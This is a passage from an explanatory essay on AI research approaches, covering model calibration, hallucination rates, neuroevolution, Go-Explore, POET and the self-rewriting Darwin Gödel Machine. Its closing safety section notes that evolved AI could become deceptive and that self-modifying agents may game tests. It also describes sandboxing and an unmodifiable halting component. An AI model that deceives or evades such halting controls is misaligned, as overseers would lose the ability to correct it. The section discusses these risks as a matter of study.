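Measuring uncertainty can take a lot of work even in far smaller models. Highfield described how a team including Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling examined CovidSim, a simulation that influenced the British government's response to the coronavirus in 2020. It had 940 parameters, and standard methods could handle only about ten. The team picked 60 that looked important, found that 19 of them dominated the predictions, and ran the model thousands of times on a supercomputer. In one scenario, the average death toll was almost double that of the single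 run in an influential report, which is a strong argument for measuring uncertainty.

Coveney and Edeling now have a method for estimating how uncertainty in a neural network's weights affects some predictions, without first needing to identify which weights matter most. Highfield, who has written with Coveney, noted that nobody has yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's false statements.

Other methods can produce calibrated answers with less computation. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that image classifiers tended to be overconfident, and that adjusting a single number after training largely corrected this. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that after GPT-4's initial training on text, its confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. Nobody had built in Bayesian inference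 over the model's weights. The further training that made GPT-4 a useful assistant then made this match worse.

These results count against the strongest version of Ghahramani's claim, since a network can be well calibrated on familiar questions without averaging over its weights. His case is stronger for unfamiliar questions. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested networks on data that differed increasingly from their training data. Calibrating a network after training became less reliable as the difference grew, and averaging several separately trained networks generally gave the best results. This averaging is a rough version of what Ghahramani recommended, although it doesn't require a prior or Bayes' rule.

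### Guessing and declining to answer

Leading models still differ widely in how they behave when they don't know a fact. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a "hallucination rate" of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

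The 59 percent rate measures how often Astra guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it did not get right. It does not mean that 59 percent of Astra's answers are false. A model that knew 60 answers out of 100 and had the same rate would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 times. A model that declined every question would score zero, the best possible result.

The rate alone therefore does not establish whether a model is calibrated, since it may be low because the model declines too often or high because the stakes favor guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, even a perfectly calibrated model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50 percent. Developers can change how often a model guesses just by changing what they reward in training.

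Artificial Analysis measured how often the models guessed, so Google's low figures could reflect either better estimates of uncertainty or a greater tendency to decline to answer. They are not evidence for Ghahramani's methods, even though he is a vice president at Google, which makes Gemini.

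## Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune's case for evolution and open-ended search

Marcus and Ghahramani each thought neural networks lacked something in particular. Stanley and Clune doubted that researchers would ever find all the missing pieces by hand, and wanted to use a search process loosely modelled on biological evolution. Both had worked on neuroevolution, which improves neural networks by changing them at random and keeping the changes that work.

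### AI-generating algorithms

While at Uber, Clune stated this view most fully in *AI-GAs* (2019). He thought most researchers were on a "manual path" to general AI, by which he meant, roughly, AI "as smart or smarter than humans". In his view, they were discovering the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and someone would eventually have to combine them all. He listed nearly 60 possible blocks, including causal reasoning, which Marcus wanted to build in, and Bayesian learning, Ghahramani's specialty. Clune expected that an algorithm could discover such blocks, or something better, on its own.

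Clune called this an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, and divided it into three parts. The first searches for good architectures, or layouts of a network's units and connections. The second learns the learning algorithm. A slow outer process adjusts a network until it picks up new tasks quickly, much as evolution produced brains that learn within a lifetime. The third generates training environments, so that the learner always has problems suited to its current abilities. Clune thought this third part was the hardest and the least studied.

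Clune's main evidence came from the history of machine learning. For years, programmers wrote detectors for edges and textures in images by hand, and learning algorithms used them. Around 2012, networks with enough data and computing power began to learn their own detectors and did better. Clune expected learned architectures and learning algorithms to overtake hand-designed ones in the same way.

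He also pointed out that evolution has already produced human intelligence, so a process of this kind can work. But evolution had a planet and billions of years. Clune accepted that computation was the main drawback of his plan, but bet that researchers could copy the important features of evolution without most of the computation. He thought an AI-GA was more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, though he was very unsure.

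Stanley and Clune favored open-ended search over simply rewarding a system for becoming more intelligent. Open-ended search keeps producing new problems and solutions and saves the interesting ones in case they turn out to be useful later. Clune illustrated the problem with direct rewards using an example from Stanley and Joel Lehman, another member of the lab. If someone tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests, every bacterium would fail and the breeder would not know which to keep. Pursuing a goal directly can also lead in the wrong direction. Rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came out of radar research.

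Clune insisted that AI-GAs were not an "evolutionary approach", since the outer process could use other methods. He also worried that colleagues who had rejected evolutionary methods would dismiss the idea without reading about it.

### Deep Neuroevolution

Ordinary training calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether mutation and selection could train a large network without the gradient.

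They created a population of about 1,000 networks, each with over four million random weights, and had every network play an Atari game from the pixels on the screen. The highest scorers became parents. Each child was a copy of one parent with a small random number added to every weight:

child's weights = parent's weights + σ × random noise

Here σ sets the size of the mutations. The best network also survived unchanged, and the cycle repeated for hundreds of generations.

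Such and colleagues compared their genetic algorithm with three established methods on 13 games: DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep network; A3C, another gradient-based method; and evolution strategies, which estimate the gradient from random variations. The genetic algorithm, DQN and evolution strategies each got the best score on three games, and A3C did so on four. Scores on individual games differed widely. On Frostbite the genetic algorithm scored 4,536 and DQN 797, but on Asterix the genetic algorithm scored 1,850 and A3C 22,140.

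They also generated networks at random and kept the best one, with no evolution. This beat DQN on three games, including Frostbite, where it scored 1,164. The genetic algorithm outscored random search on every game, so selection helped. But random search's wins over DQN suggest that some of these games were easier than researchers had assumed, which makes high scores on them weaker evidence that a method is good.

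An evolutionary run took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, compared with seven to ten days for DQN, and needed about a fifth of DQN's computation. But it used five times as many frames of play, which would matter for a robot learning in the real world. It was also much weaker at teaching a simulated humanoid to walk, taking about 15 times longer than evolution strategies to reach a slightly worse result.

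A maze experiment tested the argument about misleading goals. A simulated robot earned more reward as its straight-line distance to the exit shrank, which drew it into dead ends. Every method that pursued the reward failed. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley had invented earlier, ignored the reward, selected the networks whose behaviour differed most from that of others, and found the exit.

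### Go-Explore

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which points are so rare that a program playing at random learns almost nothing. The best algorithm before Go-Explore averaged 11,347 points, according to Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*.

In *First return, then explore*, which Nature published in 2021, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) blamed two faults in existing methods. A program could lose track of promising places it had already reached, and its random moves to find new places could prevent it from getting back to the old ones.

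Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it, takes 100 mostly random actions from there, and adds anything new to the archive along with the moves that led to it. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each screen to a coarse grey picture and groups screens whose pictures look alike into one "cell". When it finds a better route to a known cell, that route replaces the old one.

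The stored routes are fixed sequences of button presses, so a slight change in the game can make them fail. In a second stage, Ecoffet and colleagues therefore trained a network to match or beat these routes while the game randomly interfered with its actions.

The researchers could also supply knowledge of the game by defining cells by the player's room, position and level and the keys he was carrying. *Go-Explore* (2019) and the later paper give these average scores:

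| Version | Knowledge of the game | How it returns to a cell | Score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No | Loads a saved state | 43,763 |
| 2019 | Yes | Loads a saved state | 666,474 |
| 2020 | No | Loads a saved state | 43,791 |
| 2020 | Yes | Loads a saved state | 1,731,645 |
| 2020 | Yes | Plays its way back | 97,728 |

An average human player scores 4,753, and the human record was 1.2 million. Without knowledge of the game, Go-Explore roughly quadrupled the previous best score. Adding that knowledge multiplied its 2020 score by 40, which supports Marcus's point that a little built-in structure can help a great deal.

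Loading a saved state, like reloading a saved game just before a difficult jump, gave the algorithm an advantage over rivals that had to play from the beginning each time. A real robot also cannot undo a fall. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that engineers already train most robots in simulators, which can load saved states, and that the finished network plays without loading them. In a simulated test, networks trained this way put an object on the correct shelf in 99 percent of trials, whereas a standard algorithm earned no rewards in a billion frames.

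They also built the version in the last row of the table, which learns to play its way back to a cell. It scored over eight times the previous best, so Go-Explore's success did not depend entirely on saved states. But it scored less than 6 percent as much as the version that used them, and it still relied on knowledge of the game. In the paper, they did not test a version on Montezuma's Revenge that had neither saved states nor knowledge of the game.

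### POET

In both of those experiments, people chose the problem. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) had the algorithm generate problems as well as solve them, which was the lab's first real attempt at the third part of Clune's plan.

The problems were two-dimensional obstacle courses, and the solutions were small networks that controlled a two-legged walker. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. It then repeatedly creates new courses by altering the gaps, stumps, stairs or roughness of existing ones, trains each walker on its own course, and tests walkers on one another's courses. A walker that outperforms a course's current walker replaces it. POET keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it gives priority to the most unusual courses.

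Training uses evolution strategies. The program makes n random variations of a walker's weights, ε₁ to εₙ, scores the resulting walkers as E₁ to Eₙ, and shifts the original weights by

α × (E₁ε₁ + E₂ε₂ + … + Eₙεₙ) / (nσ)

where α sets the step size and σ the size of the variations. Suppose there is only one weight and two variations, +1 and −1, which score 12 and 8. The sum is 12 − 8 = 4, so the weight goes up. Whereas the genetic algorithm keeps the winners and throws away the rest, evolution strategies learn from the losers too.

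Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on difficult courses that POET had created and solved. A walker needed 230 points to count as successful. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle. The researchers then trained walkers on a sequence of steadily harder courses leading up to each target, using as much computation as POET had. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but failed on the harder ones.

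These comparisons favor POET, because the researchers tested its rivals only on courses that POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some after-the-fact analysis is hard to avoid when an algorithm has no target set in advance. A fairer test compared POET with a version that did not move walkers between courses, since each version invented its own courses. Without these transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

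In one case, POET improved a walker's gait on flat ground by transferring a copy to a course with small stumps and back, which few people would have thought to try. The original walker had learned to shuffle along in a crouch and was stuck with that gait. The copy kept tripping on the stumps until it learned to stand up. The upright walker then replaced the crouching one on the flat course and, with more training, scored 349, while the crouching gait reached 309 with the same computation.

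POET was still a long way from endless invention. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores to train walkers whose networks had fewer than 3,000 weights. However long it ran, it could only produce more gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. Clune admitted that it could never create a door, a swimming world or a game of chess. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledged that the original had trouble balancing creativity with optimization.

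### Evolution with language models

The major advances after 2020 came from large language models instead of evolved agents. People designed the models' architecture and training method, and most of what the models learned came from text that people had written. Clune had allowed that the manual path might need only a few building blocks, but he argued that such a simple recipe would vindicate the AI-GA approach. This is too generous to his theory, because it would then be right whichever path succeeded. He has a better case on learned learning algorithms, the second part of his plan. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which resembles what he wanted. But this ability emerged from training on human text and didn't require evolution.

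After leaving Uber, Stanley and Clune began to use language models in their research. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces a line of work from *Evolution through Large Models*, which Stanley co-wrote with Lehman and others. Random changes to a computer program usually break it, so *Evolution through Large Models* uses a language model trained on code to propose mutations that look more like the edits a programmer might make.

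Stanley and Clune both worked on another project, OMNI, which used language models to judge which new tasks people would find interesting. Clune had written in 2019 that he did not know what to reward an environment generator for. Language models had learned from human writing, which contains a great deal of evidence about what people find interesting.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Clune later became a professor at the University of British Columbia. He was a senior author on *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which described a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests it.

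The system starts with one agent, built from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools for running commands and editing files. The agent reads the logs of its own failures on a coding test, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code. The system adds the new agent to an archive if it can still edit code. It then picks another parent, favoring agents that score well and have few offspring, though any agent in the archive has some chance of being picked.

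After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agent learned practical improvements, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

Picking the best of many agents exaggerates the gain, because some will have scored well by luck. The winner scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot problems used during the search, but only 30.7 percent on the full test. The SWE-bench figure may be inflated in the same way. But the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, which was not used in its search, about twice the starting agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code solved 59.5 percent of the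 SWE-bench problems and the original code solved 19 percent. The code around a model can therefore matter a great deal, as Marcus had argued about Claude Code, although much of this code just made better use of the model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two ideas behind the system separately. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the changes, and the system also did worse when it kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. These results are the best evidence so far that saving apparent failures is useful outside games and obstacle courses.

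However, the machine did not change the language model that did most of its reasoning. It also could not alter its rules for choosing parents, and a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Later systems have changed parts of this design. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

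AI companies are now automating some of their own research too. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). Clune was right to expect AI to take over the design of AI, but the models now doing this came from the manual path.

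### Safety

Clune thought his own proposal was more dangerous than the manual path. It was meant to start a runaway process that ends in something more intelligent than people, and the last necessary ingredient might be in place without anyone noticing. Its creators would also have less control over the resulting AI's values. If they copied the violent competition of natural evolution, they might get an AI that was deceptive or cruel because those traits had helped it survive. He also said simulated creatures might suffer along the way, as animals have.

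He published anyway, after long discussions with people who disagreed. He thought that if this was the fastest route to general AI, someone would take it, and society would be better off knowing the risks beforehand.

Zhang and colleagues had a more immediate worry, that a system that rewrites itself to score well on a test may pick up faults the test does not measure and pass them on to later versions whose code is increasingly hard to understand. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change, and reported no sign of harmful behaviour. They also suggested giving such systems a part that cannot be modified and can halt the rest. Designers would have to protect that part especially carefully in a system like Hyperagents, which can rewrite its own procedure for making changes.
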